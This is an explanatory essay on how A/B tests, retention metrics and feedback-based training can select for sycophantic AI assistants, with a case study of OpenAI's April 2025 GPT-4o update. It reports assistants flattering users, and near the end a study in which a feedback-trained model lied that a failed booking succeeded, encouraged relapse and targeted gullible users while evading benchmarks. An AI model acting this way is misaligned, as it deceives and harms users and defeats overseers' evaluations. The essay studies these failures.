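Reporting breadth alongside depth helps, and V11, V13 and V14 raised both, but breadth, like depth, can rise while people leave. Suppose the heavy users above are active five days a week and the light users one, which gives 300 active days out of 700, or a breadth of 43%. If 25 light users leave and the heavy users spread the same messages over six days, there are 325 active days out of 700. Breadth rises by 8%, and depth rises too, although a quarter of the users have left.

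There is no sign that this happened at Meta. Reporting the share of users in each arm who engaged at all would be the simplest way to rule it out, but Nie and colleagues report only the lifts in breadth and depth.

### A few people can account for the average

Suppose that 99% of users use an assistant 1% more with a new version, and the remaining 1% double their use because they have become dependent on it. If everyone started from the same level, the lift in average use is

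$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 100\% = 1.99\%.$$

Half of the lift comes from 1% of users. A version that made everyone use the assistant 1.99% more would produce the same lift. With 10 million users, though, the first version would leave 100,000 people dependent.

People rarely start from the same level of use. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* points out that a few heavy users often generate most of the activity on online platforms. If the 1% who become dependent already used the assistant ten times as much as everyone else, and they double their use while everyone else's rises by 1%, total use rises by 10.1%, and the dependent users account for 91% of the rise. That would look like an excellent result, particularly since use rose in both groups.

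Analysts can look for this by grouping users by how much they used the product before the test and calculating the lift in each group. They can also check whether the heaviest 1% of users in the test arm use the product more than the heaviest 1% in the control arm. Neither method identifies the individuals whose use doubled, because no one knows how much any of them would have used the old version. Usage data also can't separate dependence from a good reason to use the assistant more, such as a new job.

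### Users in the two arms write different prompts

An A/B test also produces thousands of conversations with each version, so a company might try to measure dispositions directly from the logs, for example by having a grader count how often each version gives in to a mistaken objection. This comparison is difficult because the two groups of users, though alike when the test starts, send increasingly different prompts as they respond to different models.

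Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). They randomly assigned 1,893 people to use DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote their prompts, and asked them to reproduce a target image in ten attempts. People who used DALL-E 3 without rewriting came closer to the target than those who used DALL-E 2, and they wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The difference in length grew over successive attempts.

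To separate the two causes, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. With $Q(m, x)$ for the average quality that model $m$ achieves on prompts $x$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ for the prompts that people wrote for each model,

$$\underbrace{Q(3,x_3) - Q(2,x_2)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{Q(3,x_2) - Q(2,x_2)}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{Q(3,x_3) - Q(3,x_2)}_{\text{better prompts}}.$$

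In a study by Jahani and colleagues, the better model accounted for 51% of the gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, and better prompts accounted for the rest. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no significant improvement on DALL-E 2, so the users had adapted to what their model could do. The study covered a single session with images, and Jahani and colleagues caution that text may be different. The effect could well be stronger in a conversation, because each message responds to the model's previous answer.

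The same arithmetic applies to a disposition. Let $u_A(x)$ and $u_B(x)$ be the shares of each kind of prompt in the two arms, and $P_A(b \mid x)$ and $P_B(b \mid x)$ the rates at which the two versions show the behaviour. The difference between the logged rates is

$$\sum_x u_A(x)\big[P_B(b \mid x) - P_A(b \mid x)\big] + \sum_x \big[u_B(x) - u_A(x)\big]P_B(b \mid x).$$

The left-hand sum is the change in the model on the prompts that users of version A sent, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the change in prompts.

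Let version A be the model from the first section's example, which gives way in 5% of factual disputes and 40% of personal ones, or 12% overall when four disputes in five are factual. Version B is firmer, giving way in 3% and 30%, but it is also warmer, so people bring it more personal problems and these make up 40% of the disputes. Its logged rate is

$$0.6 \times 3\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 13.8\%.$$

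Version B gives in less often than version A in both kinds of dispute, but its overall rate in the logs is higher, at 13.8% compared with 12.0%. On version A's mix of disputes, B's rate would be 8.4%, so the change in the model lowered the rate by 3.6 points and the change in prompts raised it by 5.4. The 13.8% is a real result of releasing B and is useful for estimating how often users will get a weak answer, but it doesn't show that B is more sycophantic than A.

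Analysts could fix the mix of topics at what each user asked about before the test. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) tests a related correction on simulated data, in which 100,000 users did different amounts of coding, writing and other tasks. Estimates of the effect of better answers on engagement recovered 62% of the true effect when based on each user's current mix of tasks, and 87% when based on the mix before the update. These percentages depend on the simulation's design. In a real product, fixing the topics would also miss changes within a topic, such as longer prompts or more forceful objections.

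Each user's first message after assignment is mostly free of this problem, since the user hasn't yet seen the version's answers. But a first message rarely contains an objection to something the model has said, so the replies to it can't show whether the model backs down. To compare that behaviour fairly, the company has to give both versions the same prompts, including the same earlier conversation.

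## Novelty, habit and return rates

Users' reactions to a version also change as they get used to it, even if the version stays the same. A lift measured in the first week of a test can shrink, grow or turn negative over the following months.

A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that occurs because a version is new, and it fades as users get used to the version. People may try a new model on many kinds of questions out of curiosity, then return to their usual habits. In a primacy effect, people who are used to the old version use the new one less at first, then more as they adapt.

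*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's msn.com homepage that replaced a button opening Outlook.com with one opening the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on the button, 27% on the button next to it and 4.7% on the whole page, but the gain on the button shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that people who expected Outlook.com kept clicking, and tried the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked. The researchers stopped the test early to avoid annoying more users. A new version of an assistant might also get extra messages in its first week from people trying to get the kind of answer they are used to.

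### Checks and estimators

The simplest check is to plot the lift by days of exposure, meaning the number of days on which a user has used the new version. Calendar days are less useful because users enter a test on different dates, so any one date mixes newcomers with people in their second week. But only frequent visitors reach a fifth day of exposure. Suppose regular users use the new version 6% more than the old one, occasional users use both equally, and each group accounts for half of all activity on the first day. The plot will start at 3% and climb to 6% as the occasional users drop out of it, although nobody's reaction has changed. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) warns that tests that start on a weekend can also produce a trend that looks like a novelty effect.

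Analysts can also compare existing users with people who sign up during the test. New users have no habits from the old version. If the lift among existing users starts far from the lift among new users and then moves towards it, habit or novelty is a likely reason. A lasting gap is harder to interpret, because new users may bring different tasks.

The most direct check is a long-term control group, a small share of users whom the company keeps on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. For an assistant, this is expensive because the company has to keep running the old model, and it leaves the people in the group with that model's faults. At least seven online platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from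 15 platforms and four universities.

Formulas can separate the immediate effect of a version from the change that comes with experience. Let $C_t$ and $T_t$ be the average metric in the control and test arms in week $t$. Sadeghi and colleagues assume that the expected values are

$$E[C_t] = \alpha + \beta_t, \qquad E[T_t] = \alpha + \beta_t + \tau + \delta_t.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the starting level, $\beta_t$ is anything that affects everyone in that week (such as a holiday), $\tau$ is the immediate effect of the new version, and $\delta_t$ is the change in users' reaction since the first week, so $\delta_1 = 0$. If the immediate effect is positive, a negative $\delta_t$ suggests novelty. A positive $\delta_t$ suggests primacy. Sadeghi and colleagues estimate it by subtracting the control arm's change from the test arm's change:

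$$\hat\delta_t = (T_t - T_1) - (C_t - C_1).$$

This estimator needs no change to the experiment, but it assumes that the immediate effect is the same every week. If the new version is especially good at homework, the lift will rise when term starts, and the estimator will incorrectly count the rise as a change in users' reaction.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's Search Ads group tested whether people learn to ignore ads after seeing poor ones. After a long A/B test, the group gave both arms the same version, so any remaining difference had to come from what users had experienced during the test. The result is available only after the test ends, which can take months.

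They therefore added an extra group that received the new version for one day only. Every day they drew this group afresh from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the old version. On any given day, the extra group and the test arm saw the same version but had different pasts. With $F_t$ for the extra group's average, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta_t = T_t - F_t.$$

Sadeghi and colleagues describe a staggered variant that splits $n$ users into $k$ equal groups and moves the groups to the new version one at a time. Its estimate has a variance of $2k\sigma^2/n$, compared with $8(1-\rho)\sigma^2/n$ for their own estimator, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one user's metric in one period and $\rho$ is the correlation between the same user's results in two periods. With 14 groups and a correlation of 0.5, the staggered design has seven times the variance, so it protects against seasonal effects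 but needs many more users for the same precision.

### A gain that becomes a loss

In an invented example, half of an assistant's users receive a version that flatters them more. They enjoy the praise at first, but some notice that the assistant praises everything and stop coming back. Meanwhile, a new school term raises use in both groups. The table shows the share of days on which users were active.

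| Week | Old version | New version | Lift | Change in reaction ($\hat\delta_t$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 21.0% | +5.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 21.0% | 21.2% | +1.0% | −0.8 points |
| 5 | 22.0% | 21.8% | −0.9% | −1.2 points |
| 9 | 22.0% | 21.5% | −2.3% | −1.5 points |

A company that stopped the test after one week would release the flattering version. If it then tracked only that version, it would see use rise from 21.0% to 21.5% in two months and conclude that the release had gone well.

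The gap between the arms in week $t$ follows the curve

$$T_t - C_t = -0.6 + 1.6 \times 2^{-(t-1)/2}$$

in percentage points. It starts at 1.0, covers half of the remaining distance to its final value of −0.6 every two weeks, and crosses zero during week 4. Hohnhold and colleagues found that exponential curves of this kind fitted changes in how people clicked on ads reasonably well. Running the test for longer helps less than one might expect if the analysts report the average gap over all weeks so far, which is a common estimate. In this example, that average stays positive until week 9.

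An extra group first shown the flattering version in week 9 would be active on 23.0% of days, if novelty affected them as it did everyone else. The test arm's 21.5% is 1.5 points lower, which matches the last row of the table.

### How often effects change sign

Reversals like this seem to be rare. Most of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop did not consider them a common problem, and thought the literature exaggerates them because they are interesting. They cite an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. But effects often change in size. At Pinterest, a test of notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first and 2.5% later.

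The exceptions matter for assistants because many of them involve the quality of content. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with weaker filters against clickbait and similar material. After a month this group was more active by most measures and was shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the control group's after three months. As with clickbait, people respond to flattery at once and may tire of it later, but nobody has published a comparable test of a flattering assistant over several months.

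Return rates also settle slowly. According to the workshop participants, a change in how a social media platform ranks posts can take about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially at that rate, only about 15% of it appears in the first week. Meta's one-week tests of its role-play characters may therefore have missed most of any lasting effect on return visits, if the characters' users respond as slowly.

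### Liking and wanting in month-long studies

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned different kinds of conversation and measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. They also tested ChatGPT's more human-like voice mode, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report made no difference in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

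That finding does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. It is still a reason not to assume that rising use means users are benefiting more.

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM study of raters, and her colleagues randomised the assistant's manner instead in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activations. Adding it made the model more relationship-seeking, so that it joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed interest in the user as a friend would. Subtracting it made the model formal and detached. They made five variants of one model and assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one, which they talked to for five to ten minutes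 every weekday for four weeks.

They borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to continue it. To measure liking, they had participants rate each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking variants 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because participants tired of the relationship-seeking variants and came to like the others more. A company that collected ratings after one conversation would have correctly identified the more engaging group, but would have overestimated the lasting appeal of relationship-seeking nearly threefold. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups at any stage.

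The evidence on wanting is more mixed. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking variants. But most of the rise came in the final week, so it may reflect the coming loss of access more than growing dependence. Participants who talked to relationship-seeking variants also scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship. People who had only one conversation with such a variant showed no such difference a month later.

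Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The study describes the 23.0% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The observed share is lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together, and the 23% alone isn't evidence that they diverged. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking variant instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person ended up wanting the AI more and liking it less.

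A month of using a relationship-seeking variant made no discernible difference to participants' emotional or social health. The study can't show how relationship-seeking affects return rates, because participants returned on a set schedule. It does show that a model's manner can make people want more interaction without making the model seem more helpful, which would have to happen for retention to rise without usefulness.

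### What a return visit shows

An OpenAI spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This reasoning has some merit, since returning takes time, users can easily switch to rival assistants, and people soon abandon a tool that gets things wrong. A single charming answer is also less likely to earn a return visit than to earn a thumbs-up.

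People return to an assistant because it is useful, but also out of habit, for company or because they enjoy praise. Some useful answers reduce visits, since a person who learns how to write a spreadsheet formula no longer needs to ask.

Critics argue that A/B tests select for traits that keep users, whatever the company intends. A new version changes many behaviours at once, and the company releases it if retention goes up, so traits that raise retention accumulate. These include flattery, reluctance to admit ignorance, and ending every answer with another question. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits this account. Four OpenAI employees said that people in its A/B test were more likely to return daily, and the company later admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

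A rough calculation shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose a company tests five candidates for each release and picks the one with the highest retention, and the correlation between sycophancy and retention among candidates is 0.3. The best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on retention, so on average it is $0.3 \times 1.16 = 0.35$ standard deviations above the mean on sycophancy. That is a small increase for one release, but if each new set of candidates scatters around the previous winner in the same way, ten releases add up to 3.5 standard deviations.

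The argument depends on sycophancy being correlated with users returning. If users left because of sycophancy, the same procedure would reduce it, and that may well happen among people who use an assistant for code. Companies also apply other tests first. OpenAI had narrowed its GPT-4o candidates to a handful with the best results on intelligence and safety, but such a filter limits only the traits it measures. The critics are right that selection can favour a trait without anyone intending it, but they can't tell from the procedure alone which traits it favours.

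Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a way to think about users whose immediate choices differ from their considered preferences. Their example is a guest who empties a bowl of crisps and would rather the host didn't refill it. They model a person using an online platform as two selves. The considered self gains an average value $\bar{v}$ from each item and gives up $W$, the value of doing something else. After each item it still has a use for another with probability $q$. The impulsive self carries on to the next item with probability $p$, whether or not the considered self has had enough. The expected length of a session $T$ and its net value to the considered self $S$ are

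$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If a visit would have negative net value, the considered self doesn't visit, and both quantities are zero. The model describes social media and similar platforms, but one can read an item as an exchange with an assistant. The table uses $\bar{v} = 1.5$ and $W = 1$.

| Version | $p$ | $q$ | Session length | Net value to the user |
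|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More useful | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to put down | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Session length rises from 5 to 6 exchanges whether the company makes the assistant more useful or harder to put down. If the company keeps increasing $p$, sessions lengthen to 7.5 exchanges, at which point the user gets no net benefit from the visit. Any further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ can change, the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with no net benefit.

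In this model, retention is a better measure than session length because users decide on reflection whether to visit. Users who return expect the visit to be worth their time, which supports part of OpenAI's defence. Retention would also start to fall before everyone quit, since those with the most valuable alternatives would leave first.

The defence weakens where the model's assumptions fail. Some people open an app as impulsively as they keep scrolling. The model also assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them, and flattery interferes with that estimate. The people who called Cheng and colleagues' affirming AI models "objective" or "fair" might think carefully before returning and still misjudge what they were getting. Their return would show that they valued the advice, but not that it was good.

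### Users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. But Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the models that October and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations.

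Also in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Users who complained about losing GPT-4o could have missed it for reasons other than its flattery, so their complaints don't prove that GPT-5 was the more honest model. They may have missed its warmth, which is different from agreement, or found GPT-5 worse at some of the things they used GPT-4o for. Habit would also have produced complaints about almost any replacement. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at parting grew over the month even among people who talked to the detached variants, so attachment to a familiar model is weak evidence of how that model behaves.

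Two of the standard checks would have helped separate these explanations. People who joined ChatGPT after August had no habit of using GPT-4o, so their return rates would show how GPT-5 did with users who weren't comparing the two. Complaints that came from habit should also have faded within weeks or months, while complaints about worse answers should have lasted. Neither check would measure whether GPT-5 gave way to mistaken objections less often than GPT-4o. The 5% goal has the same limitation, since OpenAI could reach it by making answers more useful or by restoring the validation people missed.

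By the end of November 2025, OpenAI let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, with options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". In December, the company declared a "code red", two weeks after Google released a widely praised model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* reports that its priorities included more personalisation.

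Letting people choose a personality makes return rates harder to interpret. People who pick "friendly" may return more often because the setting suits them, or because they were already more attached to ChatGPT. Each personality can also change how readily the model agrees with users, so a single retention figure for ChatGPT would average over several dispositions.

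## Training on the signals and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company makes a handful of comparisons when it uses ratings or return rates to choose between finished models, but millions when it puts the same signal into the training reward. Han and colleagues trained a version of Meta's assistant for about 10,000 steps, with a batch size of 128 and four candidate answers per prompt, or roughly five million scored answers. Training makes any feature that raises the score more common, whether or not it improves the answers. The company may have checked beforehand that the signal correlated with quality, but only on the old model's answers, and training moves the model away from those.

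### How a small tilt grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model. In its idealised form, the model maximises reward and pays a penalty for straying from its starting behaviour. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by an exponential of its reward:

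$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let the prompt contain a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers. Training changes the share that agree by

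$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

so agreement rises whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Agreement rises to 29% with $\beta = 1$ and to 65% with $\beta = 4$. If the correcting answers score 0.5 higher instead, agreement falls to 13% with $\beta = 1$ and to 3% with $\beta = 4$. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief ($p = 0$), agreement stays at zero, so firm knowledge gives some protection.

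The results of light training can also mislead about the effects of heavier training. Suppose that correcting answers all score 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the remaining tenth, perhaps the most charming, score 3. Correcting answers score higher on average. If 20% of answers agree before training, light training ($\beta = 0.5$) lowers that share to 17%, but heavier training ($\beta = 2$) raises it to 58%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few charming answers. A company that tested a lightly trained version would see sycophancy fall and might then train harder, which would increase it.

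### The release

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch a year earlier. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately, then combines them in a single model. The candidate for the April update included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and to how recent the training data was. Thumbs were not entirely new to OpenAI's training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement OpenAI published a few days before its detailed account of 2 May, mentions them as a normal way of teaching its models.

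The offline evaluations, which cover subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, report that users preferred the winning version, which employees called HH, and returned to it more often. OpenAI itself says only that the people who tried the model seemed to like it.

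No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work did not yet inform release decisions. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. According to the Times, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

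The remaining check was the "vibe check", OpenAI's name for having experts talk to each candidate before release. These experts thought something was wrong, but the two accounts differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI writes that some testers felt the model was slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. According to three employees they spoke to, the team also opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If their report is right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning rather than a vague unease. Both accounts agree that the company released the model because its metrics were good.

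OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day.

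The complaints don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about what most users liked. The people who complained were the most vocal users, and the majority may have gone on enjoying HH. Those who complained also had information that people in the test lacked. A user who is told that their idea is brilliant may believe it until they see screenshots of the model telling many strangers the same thing.

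### Two accounts of the cause

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes had each looked beneficial on their own but together may have made the model more sycophantic, by weakening the influence of the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so broadly. The Times gives a simpler cause, reporting that teams that examined HH found the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

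Changes to a reward that are harmless separately can favor flattery when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. If only one new signal is added, with 20% of the weight, the candid answer still leads by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. If both are added, with 20% each, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Testing each signal separately would not reveal this problem.

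Neither account describes retraining the same model without the thumbs reward, which would show whether that reward caused the sycophancy. The case is therefore good evidence that a more sycophantic model can pass offline evaluations and win an A/B test, but weaker evidence that thumbs caused the sycophancy.

The version OpenAI restored, called GG internally, was also sycophantic. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which may be true compared with HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. The long, damaging conversations they describe continued through the spring and summer, so HH, which was in general use for less than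 a week, cannot account for most of them.

GG was presumably also the control arm when OpenAI tested HH. If so, the test compared two sycophantic models, and the result showed which one users preferred but did not show that both flattered them too much.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's main commitment was to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. This rule could have stopped HH if the decision-makers had taken the testers' unease seriously. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and give spot checks more weight. It promised to better check whether its models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave, and to announce even subtle updates along with their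 known limitations.

Some releases would also have an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. Their comments would be more detailed than thumbs ratings, but volunteers are unlikely to resemble the people most susceptible to flattery.

In its earlier, shorter statement, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead of short-term feedback. That should help with advice that users later find to be bad, but not with advice whose faults they never discover. OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

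### Do people's preferences favour agreement?

OpenAI's explanation depends on people's feedback rewarding agreeable answers. Shapira and colleagues tested this on publicly available reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers got a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

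They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others, so optimising for people's preferences doesn't always increase sycophancy. Across all the prompts, the model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

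A reward model's tilt comes from comparisons in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the choices well, the tilt depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. Counting wins can give a different result. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55% of votes in nine pairs out of ten, and 10% of votes in the tenth pair, where the error is glaring. The average log-odds are

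$$0.9 \times \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} + 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} = 0.181 - 0.220 = -0.039,$$

so the reward model will slightly favour correction, even though most pairs went the other way. A small number of raters' firm rejections can thus protect a reward model from a widespread mild preference for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the tilt is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to approve of an answer that shares it. Thumbs ratings nearly always come from the person who wrote the prompt, so if they're right, thumbs are a particularly bad source of reward.

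*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that preference data is the main cause of sycophancy. The researchers, who worked at Meta, note that agreeing with the user is often right, and they count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim needs correction or qualification. They used a model to grade how strongly the answers in three public datasets validated the user. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

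| Who chose | More validating preferred | Less validating preferred | Margin | Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers for Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The two answers were equally validating in most comparisons from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and in 40% of those from Anthropic's data. Where the answers differed, much of the preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. The exception is the last column for Chatbot Arena, whose visitors judged answers to their own questions and clearly preferred validation of bad moral claims. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and models.

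A weak preference can still be harmful. When ties are excluded, Chatbot Arena's visitors chose the more validating answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. In the formula above, with $\beta = 4$, that gap would raise agreement from 20% to 51%. Some of that extra agreement would be deserved, and no one knows which value of $\beta$ best describes a commercial training run. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but did not train a model on them, so their study doesn't show how much the preference would grow.

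They did train models on another kind of reward, a language model's grades based on a written rubric. The rubrics covered values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and the one for supportiveness rewarded validating the user's views. For each of 20 values, they trained one small Llama model with a rubric that favoured the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The result therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not that rubrics usually do.

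The largest effect they found involved no training. They gave 14 models a message from a fictional user, with or without a one-paragraph profile of that user before it. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of someone else made little difference. These results support OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although the profiles were synthetic and tidier than the memories a product would store. They also mean that an evaluation without user profiles can understate how sycophantic a model will be with people it has information about.

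### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used simulated users, because it would be unethical to train a model on real users' approval just to see how badly it turned out. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, it held conversations with language models playing users, which also rated its answers. The researchers then trained it to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

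| Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| The user is tempted by something harmful, such as a drug they had given up | Support for giving in | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| The user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | Hearing that all went well | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Having done it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
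| The user raises a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with calls for violence |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Random variation in the model's answers was enough to produce them, because some answers were slightly more indulgent than others and got better ratings.

In the first situation, it is unrealistic to assume that every user rewards encouragement, so the researchers made most users "non-gameable", meaning they preferred honest advice. They also put notes on each user's character into the model's memory. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage that 2% and advise everyone else properly. In one test, two users each sent the same message about shouting at a colleague and snapping at his wife. The model suggested that the user described as independent look for the causes of his anger, but told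 the user described as gullible that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

Standard evaluations mostly missed this. On one published sycophancy benchmark, the starting model scored 0.14 (higher is worse). A model trained in the first situation with only gameable users scored 0.21, and one trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13. Benchmarks rarely contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Reading a sample of conversations wouldn't reliably find it either. If the model misbehaves with 2% of users, and only in the 10% of their conversations that touch on a temptation, one conversation in 500 is affected. A reviewer who reads 200 random conversations has a two in three chance of seeing no affected ones.

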